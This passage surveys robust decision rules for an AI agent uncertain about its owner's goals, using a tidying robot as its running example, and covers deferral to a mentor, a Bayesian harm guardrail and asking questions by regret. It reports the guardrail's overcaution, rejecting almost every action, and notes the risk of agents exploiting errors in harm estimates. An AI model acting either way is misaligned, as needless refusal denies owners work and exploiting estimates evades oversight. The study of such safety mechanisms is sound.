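4. A donor should prefer one option to another only if it is better under every distribution in the set, as maximality requires.
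5. A donor who cares only about doing the most good therefore need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation.

The first premise depends on how large the future could be. If the donation changes the risk of human extinction even slightly, that change could outweigh the lives saved now. The premise would fail for a donor who gave later effects much less weight. For the second premise, Mogensen cites conflicting research on population. Saving children's lives may increase the population, or reduce it if parents respond by having fewer children, and either change could be good or bad.

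The third premise is the weakest. Mogensen admits that it rests largely on intuition, since there is no accepted theory of how wide a credal set should be. One proposal is that the set should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. James Joyce's counterexample is a coin drawn at random from an urn that contains, for each biased coin, another with the opposite bias. The coin could have almost any bias, but the probability of heads is exactly one half. Someone could argue that the unknown effects of the two donations balance in the same way, but they would need evidence of that symmetry.

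Mogensen argues only that the fourth premise is too plausible to rule out, and is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations of effective altruists, who try to give where it does the most good, are correct. But it is difficult to find a decision theory that supports these recommendations without understating how uncertain the long run is.

Switching to E-admissibility makes no difference with only two charities, but it could with more. Suppose that, under one distribution, bed nets do harm by increasing the population. Funding family planning would then probably do more good than granting wishes. E-admissibility rules out Make-A-Wish if some alternative is better under each distribution, even if the alternative differs between distributions, much as it rules out C in the study. Mogensen doubts that such alternatives are always available, since many programmes that seemed sensible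 turned out to have no effect or to make things worse.

*Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), uses mixtures against a similar argument. Suppose a donor has three options: a gamble that saves 100 lives if some claim is true, a gamble that saves 100 lives if it is false, and an action that saves one life for certain. If the donor's probabilities for the claim range from below 0.01 to above 0.99, neither gamble is better than saving one life for certain under every distribution. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles saves 50 lives in expectation under every distribution.

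The essay then claims that a $5 donation to Make-A-Wish is best under no distribution, because no amount of reflection would show it to be better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter pointed out that the three amounts might be equally good, in which case $5 could still be tied for best. The author accepted this and switched to the harder question of whether reflection could ever show an option to be at least tied for best. The general point about mixtures still holds, but it is hard to apply to real donations.

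Jesse Clifton, a judge of the competition, objected that preferring mixtures makes an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose the robot prefers its mixture to C and the coin selects B. B doesn't beat C under every weighting, so the robot no longer has its reason for rejecting C and has to stick to the result of the toss.

### Three replies to the objection

One reply is to narrow the credal set. Evidence can make these rules decisive, as the survey of 100 owners did when it left only A. Without new evidence, narrowing the set is harder to justify. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between plausible and implausible distributions, so a verdict that depends on the most extreme ones is arbitrary. In the study, B survives if the lowest weight on objective 1 is 0.37, but not if it is 0.38, and no survey is likely to settle such a small difference.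 This is a good reason to check whether the result changes when the boundary moves slightly, but not to discard an objective that fits all the data.

Another option is to add a second criterion for choosing among the remaining plans. Levi suggests that an agent may pick the E-admissible plan with the highest lower expectation. After the survey of 20 owners, the E-admissible plans are A and B, with lower expectations of 2.5 and 0.9, so the robot picks A and boxes everything. Walley would allow the same criterion among the maximal plans, but there it gives the same result as maximin, and the robot tidies the edges.

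Levi's version has a drawback, which Levi acknowledges. If B were not available, C would be E-admissible, because it beats A when the weight is below 0.3. The robot would then choose C and tidy the edges, because C's lower expectation, 3, is higher than A's. Adding B, which the robot rejects, therefore changes its choice from C to A. Minimax regret has a similar problem.

The last reply is to accept that several plans are permissible. In *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices*, Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues (2022) interpret several surviving plans as a sign that the agent lacks the information to choose between them. This is persuasive for an agent that can ask its user ("Checking a plan before acting, and when to ask" discusses what to do when several plans survive), but it offers little protection when the agent has to act now. Both rules allow the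 robot to box everything, even though this is worth 0 if the owner cares about the papers.

### Trading into a sure loss

Another objection is that incomplete preferences can lead an agent into a loss it could certainly have avoided. Suppose the robot plans to box everything (A), and a trader offers to swap that plan for sorting the papers (B). Neither plan beats the other under every weighting, so the robot may accept. The trader then offers careless boxing (E) in exchange for B. Again neither plan beats the other under every weighting, so the robot may accept and end up with E, which is worse than A by 1 under every objective.

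The rules permit these trades but don't require them. A robot that trades one plan for another only when the new plan is better under every distribution would refuse to trade A for B. Each trade it did make would raise its expected value under every distribution, so no series of trades could leave it worse off than when it started.

Schervish and colleagues prove a related result for maximin, maximality and E-admissibility. They call a bet favourable if it is the only permissible choice when the alternative is not to bet, and show that no finite collection of favourable bets can guarantee a loss. If the bets' total payoff were negative in every state, its expected value would be negative under any distribution in the credal set. At least one bet would then have a negative expected value under that distribution, so it would not be favourable. The proof covers bets that the agent is required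 to accept, and doesn't settle whether trades that it is merely allowed to make can guarantee a loss.

Refusing every optional trade can also be costly. Mogensen discusses an example by Adam Elga in which an agent learns that it will be offered two bets in quick succession. One pays $15 if a claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But if the agent's probabilities for the claim extend below 0.4 and above 0.6, each bet has a negative expected value under some distribution. The agent may therefore refuse both and give up the $5.

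Levi answers a similar worry of Walley's by saying that an agent that expects both offers should consider them together. Accepting both bets is worth $5 under every distribution and refusing both is worth nothing, so maximality rules out refusing both. Similarly, a robot that foresees both trades can see that they would leave it with E, which is worse than keeping A. This defence requires the robot to choose a policy for the whole sequence and then follow it, even if a later step would look optional on its own.

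Levi sees nothing to worry about if the agent doesn't expect the second offer. That may be right for the bets, since refusing one reasonable gamble is no mistake when the agent expects no other. It is less convincing for the trades, because a robot that has already exchanged A for B can still be offered E. The robot could avoid the loss by remembering A and refusing any plan that is worse than A under every distribution. Its choice would then depend on the plans it had given up as well as the ones it has now.

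## Checking a plan before acting, and when to ask

An agent can use a decision rule to find a plan, or to check a plan it has found by other means. The robot might choose to box everything because that plan has the highest average, then test the plan against both objectives before touching anything. If the plan fails, the robot can fall back on a default or ask the owner.

### A test against a default

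The vetting rule allows an agent to depart from a default plan d₀ only if the new plan d is at least as good under every objective in the set:

d · r ≥ d₀ · r for every r.

For a credal set, the agent instead compares expected values under every distribution in the set. The idea comes from *Knightian Decision Theory* (Bewley, 1986), which drops the assumption that people can rank every pair of options and adds an inertia assumption, that a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. Bewley requires the alternative to be strictly better, while *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) requires only that it be at least as good.

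Suppose the default is dusting (plan D), which scores 2 under both objectives. Under objective 2, boxing everything (A) scores 2 less than dusting, and careless boxing (E) scores 3 less. Sorting the papers (B) scores 2 less under objective 1. Tidying the edges (C) scores 1 more under both, so it is the only plan that passes. The test only requires that the owner be no worse off than with dusting, so C passes even though no weighting of the objectives makes it the best plan.

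A plan can pass the test even when another plan is better. After the survey of 100 owners, when the weight on objective 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.7, A and E both pass against dusting, although A beats E by 1 under both objectives. The robot still needs another rule to choose between the plans that pass.

A fair coin toss between A and B passes the test because its expected value is at least 3 under either objective, even though A and B each fail. If the test is meant to protect the owner from what the robot actually does, the robot should apply it after the coin lands.

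The robot has to evaluate both plans under the same objective. Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2020), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, study a stricter rule, in effect interval dominance applied to a status quo. If careless boxing were the default, this rule would stop the robot from switching to careful boxing. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) compares each policy with a baseline under the same model, in MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities, and looks for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement.

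### How much depends on the default

The table shows which plans pass for each possible default.

| Default | Plans that pass |
|---|---|
| A: box everything | none |
| B: sort the papers | none |
| C: tidy the edges | none |
| D: dust only | C |
| E: box everything carelessly | A |

Whoever sets the default therefore influences the result more than the robot's reasoning does. Gilboa and colleagues compare this with the law. In a criminal trial, "not guilty" is the default when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. A civil case has no obvious default, but the court still has to rule for one side. A robot deciding between two kinds of owner is closer to the civil court, unless the task can wait and doing nothing causes no damage.

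A default may also carry information. Gilboa and Wang (2017), in *On Deciding When to Decide*, give the example of an employee who doesn't know how much to pay into a pension. If the form's designers made the most common choice the default, accepting it may be sensible, though the same reasoning can lead many people to the same poor choice. By this reasoning, a robot's default deserves more trust if its owner chose it than if the factory did.

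The vetting rule depends only on which of two plans is better under each objective, not on how much better. The objectives therefore need no common zero or scale, which is an advantage over maximin and minimax regret. But this also means the rule doesn't account for how much harm inaction can do. Suppose a guest with poor eyesight is about to arrive, so that leaving the floor cluttered would score −1000 under objective 1. Boxing everything would now be 1010 better than dusting under that objective, but it would still fail the test because it is 2 worse under objective 2. If these were the only two plans, the robot would go on dusting.

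The designer could allow a plan to fall short of the default by a small amount. With a tolerance of 2, both A and B pass. But a tolerance again requires a common scale, and it doesn't help the robot choose between A and B.

### What an answer can be worth

The alternative to falling back on a default is to ask. Maximum regret, a plan's largest shortfall from the best plan for any objective in the set, puts a limit on how much the agent can gain by asking. Suppose the agent is about to carry out d, and an answer leads it to switch to e. If r is the true objective, the agent gains

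e · r − d · r ≤ max_g (g · r) − d · r ≤ MR(d).

The middle expression is the regret of d under r. No answer can be worth more than this regret, because the agent cannot do better than the best plan for r.

A robot about to box everything therefore gains 6 from a complete answer if the owner has objective 2, and nothing if they have objective 1. If interrupting the owner would lose more than 6, the robot should go ahead without asking. A smaller loss doesn't automatically justify asking, because the average gain from a complete answer is only 6(1 − p), where p is the probability of objective 1. After the survey of 100 owners, that average is between 1.8 and 3.6.

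The limit depends on what the robot would otherwise do. It is 7 for tidying the edges and 8 for dusting, so a robot whose plan has failed the check and that is about to fall back on dusting has more reason to ask than one about to box everything. These figures assume that the true objective is in the set and that the cost of asking is on the same scale as the objectives. (They also assume that the robot uses the answer to choose the best plan for the true objective, whereas some robust agents can do worse by their own standard after learning more, as "Robust plans over time: learning, updating and changes of mind" explains.)

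When the agent asks also matters. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that an agent often cannot keep its worst-case regret low if it has to make an irreversible decision before a person tells it the true reward function. The robot can move the furniture before asking about the papers, but it has to ask before it mixes the papers together in boxes.

### Choosing questions by regret

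Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide what to ask. Their agent starts with a lower and an upper bound on the reward for each state-action pair, and asks the user yes-or-no questions of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?" The agent sets b at the midpoint between the bounds, so either answer halves the interval.

They compared two ways of picking the state-action pair to ask about. One picks the pair with the widest interval. The other, called the current-solution strategy, multiplies each interval's width by how often the agent would visit the pair, either under its minimax-regret plan or under the rival plan that causes that plan's maximum regret. It then picks the pair with the largest product. In the study, a question about how much the owner values dusting would reduce the robot's uncertainty, but dusting isn't the plan the robot would choose or the best plan for either objective. The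 current-solution strategy would ask about boxes or papers instead.

The first experiment used 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 5 actions, and so 50 unknown rewards. A simulated user answered questions from a hidden true reward function. With the current-solution strategy, maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The agent had a nearly optimal plan after fewer than 50, and needed the rest to prove that the plan was good. It did this without learning most of the reward function, since the combined length of the intervals was still 67.8% of its starting value at the end. Asking about the widest interval instead reduced the combined length to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly.

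In a larger test with 900 state-action pairs, an agent divided three units of computing resource between two servers as demand changed. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, and the agent asked about only 12% of the pairs. When a maximin plan guided the questions instead, they covered 68%.

The simulated users never made mistakes, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. People may also find it hard to separate the reward for a single action from the value of what it leads to. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) instead has the user compare two complete courses of action. Each is the best course for a different possible user, and the robot picks the pair for which mistaking one user for the other would do the most harm, allowing for how probable each user is. In the study, the pair would be A and B.

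*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out two further limits of minimax regret. The agent can use it to measure how good its plan is after each answer, but not to bound in advance how many questions it will need. Low regret for one set of available plans also doesn't generally carry over to another, so a robot that acquires a new gripper may have to start asking questions again.

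### An agent that defers to a mentor

Regan and Boutilier's agent knows how its actions affect the world. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop this assumption. Their agent considers many world-models, each of which predicts both observations and rewards, and it can hand control to a mentor, such as a person. At each step it does the following:

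1. It ranks the world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well the mentor would do. If this beats its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the mentor chooses the action.

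Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world-model and the mentor's true policy are both among the candidates, and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive minimum. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

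The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, consider a doctored copy of the true world-model, which makes the same predictions until the event occurs and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. No observation can count against the copy in comparison with the true model as long as the event hasn't happened. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the agent's set, and any policy that immediately causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor. The probability that it ever causes the event for the first time on its own is at most

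(1 − β) / w,

where w is the prior probability of the doctored copy. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, or even recognize it when it happens, but it must be simple enough for a world-model in the agent's set to detect.

The bound requires extreme pessimism. If w is 0.001, setting β to 0.999 guarantees nothing, and β = 0.9999 still leaves a probability of up to 10%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, which should raise the probability of the true model and its copies before the agent takes over. The result also doesn't cover harm caused by the mentor. The performance guarantee applies only in the limit and doesn't specify how long the agent will need. The calculations are also intractable unless the set of world-models is very simple.

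### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that rejects any action whose probability of harm might exceed a limit. The true probability is unknown because several theories fit the data, and they may differ on how the world works or on what people would count as harm.

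The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones, and takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. For example, the robot is considering shredding some loose notes and has three theories about what would happen:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
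|---|---|---|
| The notes are rubbish | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| The owner has copies | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| The notes are the only record | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average probability of harm is 0.062, so a robot that averaged over the theories would go ahead if the limit were 0.1. With α = 0.05, the guardrail keeps all three theories and rejects the action, because the probability is 0.5 under the last one. With α = 0.2, it drops the last theory and estimates the probability at 0.02, which is lower than the average. A badly chosen α can therefore make the guardrail less cautious than averaging.

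Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail's estimate of the probability of harm never falls below the true value. The data don't have to be independent, which matters because an agent's own choices affect what it observes. If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent can get a simpler bound from the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. That bound holds only after enough data, and the theorem doesn't establish how much is needed.

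One test of the guardrails used a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a reward was too high. The agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. When α was that close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but gave up most of its reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. Intermediate values performed about as well as averaging over the theories.

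Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems, because a simple theory may keep classifying a harmless action as harmful however much data the agent collects. They suggest that a mentor could help by demonstrating harmless behaviour. Other open problems are how to calculate the posterior, how to turn an ordinary-language description of harm into something an agent can estimate, and how to stop an agent from finding actions that exploit errors in the estimate. Like Cohen and Hutter's, the guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the agent considers. In the experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, which was harmless there but wouldn't be for a robot carrying a hot pan.

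### When people cannot compare the options

Asking helps only if the agent interprets the answers correctly. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that the usual way of collecting preferences makes reasonable people look irrational. They study a robot that can carry out its own suggestion, keep the status quo, or let a person decide between the two. Letting the person decide is always optimal if the robot is uncertain about their preferences and they always pick what is better for them. Deferring to a person who sometimes errs is never optimal for a robot with no uncertainty, because the person can only add mistakes.

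Their argument then runs as follows:

1. A person may judge options by several standards that conflict.
2. People who supply preference data usually have to pick one option, even when they find the two incomparable.
3. To do so, they weigh the standards against each other, and the weights vary from one occasion to the next. The same person may choose A today and B tomorrow.
4. A robot that assumes a single standard treats these reversals as errors.
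5. If the robot also has no uncertainty about its estimate, it will not let that person decide.

Suppose the owner cares about both floor space and papers. Their weight on floor space averages 0.4 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. They prefer A to B whenever the weight is above 3/8, which happens about 69% of the time. They always prefer C to D, because C is better by both standards. The Bradley–Terry model, which infers differences in value from how consistently people choose, would estimate a gap of about 0.8 between A and B and a much larger gap between C and D. But C is better than D by only 1, while A is better than B by 10 on floor space and worse by 6 on papers.

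The third step is an assumption about psychology, though Benavoli and colleagues note that other accounts of forced choice have similar effects. The last step applies to fewer robots than it seems to, because a robot that is uncertain about its estimate may still let an error-prone person decide. The argument is therefore stronger against robots that rely on a single best guess than against all robots that assume complete preferences. Even so, a robot that treats the owner's conflict between two standards as noise will plan for a weighted average of them and keep no record of the conflict.

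Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they cannot compare two options, and having the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. No other action then dominates letting a rational person decide. This doesn't show that the robot should let them decide, because other actions may be undominated too. Their model also assumes that a person keeps the status quo unless the robot's suggestion is better, so the result depends on a default, as Bewley's rule does.

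The robot would also need to know why the owner declined to choose. The two options may be nearly identical, such as boxing everything in large boxes or in small ones, and then either will do. But if the owner cannot compare boxing everything with sorting the papers, a lot is at stake whichever plan the robot picks, and asking again would only force a choice that the owner might reverse tomorrow.

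## Robust plans over time: learning, updating and changes of mind

When an agent with a credal set gets an answer to a question, the usual way to revise its beliefs is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately and keep all the results. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) shows that an agent that updates this way and plans by maximin may abandon its chosen plan after hearing an answer it had already allowed for.

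### A plan that doesn't survive the answer

Suppose the robot only has to file the owner's papers, and there are three new candidate objectives. Under objective 1 the papers should be filed by date, under objective 2 by subject, and under objective 3 either will do. A survey has shown that one third of owners have objective 1. The other two thirds have objective 2 or 3, in unknown proportion. Plan f files by date, so it earns 1 under objectives 1 and 3. Plan g files by subject, so it earns 1 under objectives 2 and 3.

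The probability p of objective 2 can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Plan g earns 1 with probability 2/3 whatever p is. Plan f earns 1 with probability 1 − p, which may be as low as 1/3. A maximin agent therefore chooses g.

Before the robot starts, the owner phones and mentions that they do mind how the papers are filed. This rules out objective 3. Bayes' rule divides the remaining probabilities by their sum:

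P(1 | not 3) = (1/3) / (1/3 + p) and P(2 | not 3) = p / (1/3 + p).

As p rises from 0 to 2/3, the value of plan f falls from 1 to 1/3 and the value of plan g rises from 0 to 2/3. Plan f now has a guarantee of 1/3 and plan g has a guarantee of 0, so the robot switches to f.

| Plan | Guarantee before the call | If objective 3 is false | If objective 3 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| f: file by date | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
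| g: file by subject | 2/3 | 0 | 1 |

The robot prefers plan g before the owner answers, even though plan f is at least as good whatever the owner says. This violates dynamic consistency, which requires an agent to prefer a plan now if it will prefer that plan after every possible answer. The example is adapted from one about coloured balls in an urn in *Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003).

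An agent with a single distribution cannot get into this position, because a plan's expected value before an answer is an average of its expected values after each answer. Lowest expected values don't average this way, because the distribution that gives the lowest value can change after an answer. After the call, g's worst case is p = 0. If p is 0, two thirds of owners don't mind how their papers are filed. g would have succeeded with all of them, but the update drops those successes from the calculation.

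Minimax regret has the same weakness. If g earns an extra 0.01 under every objective, the rule narrowly favours g before the call. Afterwards g's worst regret is 0.99 and f's is about 0.34, so the robot switches to f.

### Dilation and unwelcome information

Sometimes an agent's belief interval widens no matter what the agent learns, which is called dilation. Grünwald and Halpern give Walley's example of a fair coin tossed twice, where the second toss may depend on the first in any way. Before the first toss, the probability that the second lands heads is exactly 1/2. After seeing the first toss, whichever way it landed, the agent can only say that the probability is between 0 and 1.

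Free information can harm an agent that uses maximin. Suppose the robot knows that two thirds of owners want their papers filed by subject and the rest by date. It can check whether the desk lamp is on, but it has no idea how lamps relate to filing, so its credal set allows any connection. Without looking, it files by subject and succeeds with probability 2/3. Once it has looked, the probability that the owner wants filing by subject could be anything, so its best option is to toss a coin, which guarantees only a 1/2 probability of success. The robot can work this out in advance, so it would give up as much as 1/6 in probability of success to avoid seeing the lamp.

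Grünwald and Halpern explain this with two games against an adversary who picks a distribution from the credal set. In the first game, the adversary picks before the agent makes its observation, and the agent's best strategy is the plan it would have made in advance. In the second, the adversary picks afterwards, and the agent's best strategy is to update every distribution and apply maximin again. In this second game, the observation may help the adversary more than the agent.

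The first game is usually the better description of an agent uncertain about its goal, because the owner had an objective before the robot looked at the lamp, and looking doesn't change it. The best plan in this game is to ignore the lamp and file by subject.

Updating each distribution separately also ignores how well each one predicted the observation. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.99 and another gave it 0.01, both stay in the set after the update, and maximin treats them the same.

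### Keeping to the original plan

One remedy is for the agent to choose a complete plan at the start and carry it out even if it would later prefer a different one. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) calls such an agent resolute. A resolute robot files by subject even after the call, and keeps its guarantee of 2/3.

A designer can build this kind of commitment into a robot, even though people find it difficult. A better objection is that the guarantee applies to owners in general, including those who wouldn't have minded. The owner on the phone does mind, and for all the robot knows, every owner who minds wants filing by date. This owner may reasonably prefer a robot that guarantees them 1/3 to one that guarantees them nothing. Commitment is easier to defend if the robot serves many owners and its designer cares about the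 total across them.

A resolute agent also has to compare all its complete plans at the outset, which is often impractical ("The cost of computing robust plans" covers running times). And if the agent learns something it hadn't considered possible, its plan contains no useful guidance.

### Counting what would have happened otherwise

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, wanted an update rule that would keep a maximin agent dynamically consistent. They found that the agent has to keep two things for each distribution:

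- the probabilities of the possibilities that remain, without rescaling them to add up to one
- the expected value that its plan would have earned in the branches that did not occur.

In the filing case, the remaining probabilities after the call are 1/3 for objective 1 and p for objective 2. Either plan would have earned 1 under objective 3, which had probability 2/3 − p, so the second item is 2/3 − p. The scores are

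f: 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, and g: p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3.

These are the same as before the call, so the robot still chooses g.

Appel and Kosoy's example has a fair coin and two possible environments. The agent sees how the coin landed and then says "heads" or "tails". In the first environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, if the coin landed tails, it earns 0.5 whatever it says, but if the coin landed heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent plans to say "tails" when the coin lands tails, because this helps in the first environment and makes no difference in the second.

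Now the coin lands heads. Ordinary updating makes the two answers look equally good, since each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. But the plan for tails was worth 0.5 in the first environment and only 0.25 in the second, after allowing for the coin's probability. Adding these amounts gives the following totals:

| Answer when the coin lands heads | First environment | Second environment | Lowest |
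|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent should say "tails", as it would have decided before the toss.

This method leads to the same actions as resolute planning, so the owner on the phone could make the same complaint about it. It also requires the agent to remember what it would have done in every branch that didn't occur, and how much that would have been worth. Appel and Kosoy now recommend a newer introduction, Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which uses credal sets to keep the mathematics simpler.

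### Planning backwards from the last choice

An agent that can't bind itself can at least predict its own changes of mind. It works out what it would choose at the last step, then chooses the step before on that assumption, and so on back to the start. This is backward induction, and Kikuti and colleagues call an agent that plans this way consequentialist. In the filing case, the robot foresees that it will switch to f if the owner minds, so its guarantee before the call is only 1/3. If it could avoid the call and file by subject at once, it would pay up to 1/3 to do so. (Tossing a coin between f and g after the call would raise the guarantee to 1/2, which is still less than 2/3.)

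Kikuti and colleagues adapt an example by Teddy Seidenfeld in which an agent pays to have fewer choices. An event has a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The agent can bet on it or against it, with a prize of 1, or take a sure 0.4. Betting on the event if a fair coin lands heads and against it if tails is worth 0.5, however probable the event is. The agent can pay 0.4 to bind itself to this mixed bet before the coin toss, or 0.35 to decide afterwards.

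After the toss, each bet guarantees only 0.25, so a maximin agent that had paid the lower fee and waited would take the sure 0.4 and be left with 0.05. Binding itself in advance would leave it with 0.1, so it pays the higher fee to do that. A resolute agent would pay the lower fee, make the mixed bet anyway and expect 0.15. The advantage of binding depends on the coin being fair. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives an earlier version in which the probability of heads can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.5. The mixed bet then guarantees only 0.45, and binding is worth no more than waiting and taking the sure amount.

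Interval dominance can also reject a later action that is part of a plan it would have allowed at the start. Maximality and E-admissibility never do this, and with either rule, backward induction gives the same set of plans as comparing all complete plans at the outset. This is an advantage over maximin, though it comes from the rules' permissiveness. In the filing case, both rules allow f and g before and after the call, so the robot never has to change its mind, but the rules don't help it choose between f and g.

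The agent may also have to keep track of many partial plans. If a chance event can lead to three different decisions, and two options survive at each, the agent must carry eight combinations back to the previous step.

### Rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider instead change the credal set until maximin is consistent. They call a set rectangular if the agent can freely combine its beliefs about what it will learn next with its beliefs about what would follow from each answer. They prove that an agent that satisfies Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms at every time is dynamically consistent exactly when its set is rectangular and it updates each distribution by Bayes' rule. Backward induction then gives the same result as planning in advance.

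The robot's set is not rectangular. Under one of its distributions, with p = 2/3, the owner is certain to mind how the papers are filed. Under another, with p = 0, an owner who minds is certain to have objective 1. A rectangular set containing both must also contain their combination, in which the owner is certain to have objective 1, even though only a third of owners in the survey did. In the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, the probability of objective 1 ranges from 1/9 to 1. If the robot plans with this larger set, plan g's guarantee falls to 0 while f's stays at 1/3, so it chooses f both before and after the call. Its choices are now consistent, but only because it no longer uses the survey result that made g attractive.

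Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this problem and conclude that dynamic consistency may not be appropriate in every setting. They also distinguish the distributions an agent thinks possible from the larger set it uses to make decisions. On this view, the agent uses the extra distributions to plan ahead and need not believe in them. This answers the objection that the extra distributions are inconsistent with the survey, but the robot still gives up a guarantee of 2/3 for one of 1/3.

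Whether a set is rectangular depends on the order in which the agent learns things. The robot's original set is rectangular if the robot first learns whether the owner has objective 1. If so, it files by date, and if not, it files by subject, which earns 1 under both remaining objectives. Asking "Do you want them by date?" therefore guarantees success, whereas asking "Do you mind how I file them?" lowers the robot's guarantee. An agent that can choose its questions may be able to avoid this problem entirely.

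### When the objective can change at every step

The same idea applies to rewards within a single plan. Suppose the adversary can choose the reward for each state-action pair separately, so that a low reward in one place places no limit on the rewards elsewhere. The agent can then use dynamic programming, which works backwards from later states to earlier ones:

V(s) = maxₐ [min r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

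where V(s) is the best guaranteed value from state s, and the minimum is over the rewards that the set allows for that pair. This amounts to ordinary planning with a single reward function, made up of the lowest reward for every pair.

That reward function may not describe anyone's goals. Suppose a hall has one patch of carpet and one patch of polished floor. The owner wants to protect one of them, but the robot doesn't know which. Crossing the protected patch scores −5 and crossing the other scores 0. The direct route crosses both patches, so it scores −5 under either objective. A detour that avoids both scores −7. A robot that compares whole routes will therefore go straight across. A robot that takes the worst case at each step counts −5 for the carpet and −5 for the polished floor, a total of −10, and takes the detour. This guards against an owner who changes their mind halfway down the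 hall, but the detour is worse by 2 for every owner the robot thinks possible.

Step-by-step pessimism makes more sense when the objective really can change, as when a robot takes instructions from a different person each day. It can also compensate for an incomplete list of objectives, as it did in the Lavaland experiment. In the hall, an owner may want to protect both patches even though neither listed objective includes this. But a designer who suspects this can add that owner's objective to the list and still compare whole routes.

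### Learning over many attempts

The examples so far involve one or two observations. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) studies an agent that faces the same choice many times. In a standard multi-armed bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or "arms", each with a fixed but unknown payout distribution. In Kosoy's version, each arm instead has a fixed but unknown credal set, and in every round an adversary can pick any distribution from the chosen arm's set.

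One of Kosoy's examples is a system that sets a city's traffic lights each day. The residents of one neighbourhood make a constant number of leisure trips on average, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. The system can learn the total but has to plan for any split. This resembles the filing case, where objectives 2 and 3 share a known probability in an unknown proportion.

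Kosoy's algorithm builds on a standard method that favours arms which look good on an optimistic reading of the data. The agent is optimistic about what it can still learn but pessimistic about what it can't. Its regret is the reward it could have guaranteed if it had known the credal sets, minus the reward it actually gets. For certain classes of problem, Kosoy proves that total regret over N rounds grows no faster than about √N, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per round therefore roughly halves when the number of rounds quadruples. If there is a clear gap between the best arms and the rest, total regret grows only logarithmically.

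The tradeoff is a weaker standard of success, in which the agent learns to do as well as the best worst-case plan, even if the adversary never does its worst and another arm would have earned far more. The agent also has to observe the outcome of each round and know how to score it, which a robot can't do if its owner never comments on the filing. Kosoy leaves for later work problems in which one round's action affects the next, such as tidying a study that is still tidy from yesterday.

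### Rules that recommend against themselves

An agent could also use a decision rule to choose its decision rule. Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, calls a rule self-undermining if it would reject itself in favour of another, and argues that no such rule can be correct. A rule that is right about which options are permissible can't also be right that its own use is impermissible.

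In Pettigrew's test, an agent will choose between two options whose values depend on which of two states is true. The agent doesn't know the four values in advance, and treats every combination between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its probability for the first state is an interval. The main alternative is to take the midpoint of the interval and maximize expected value.

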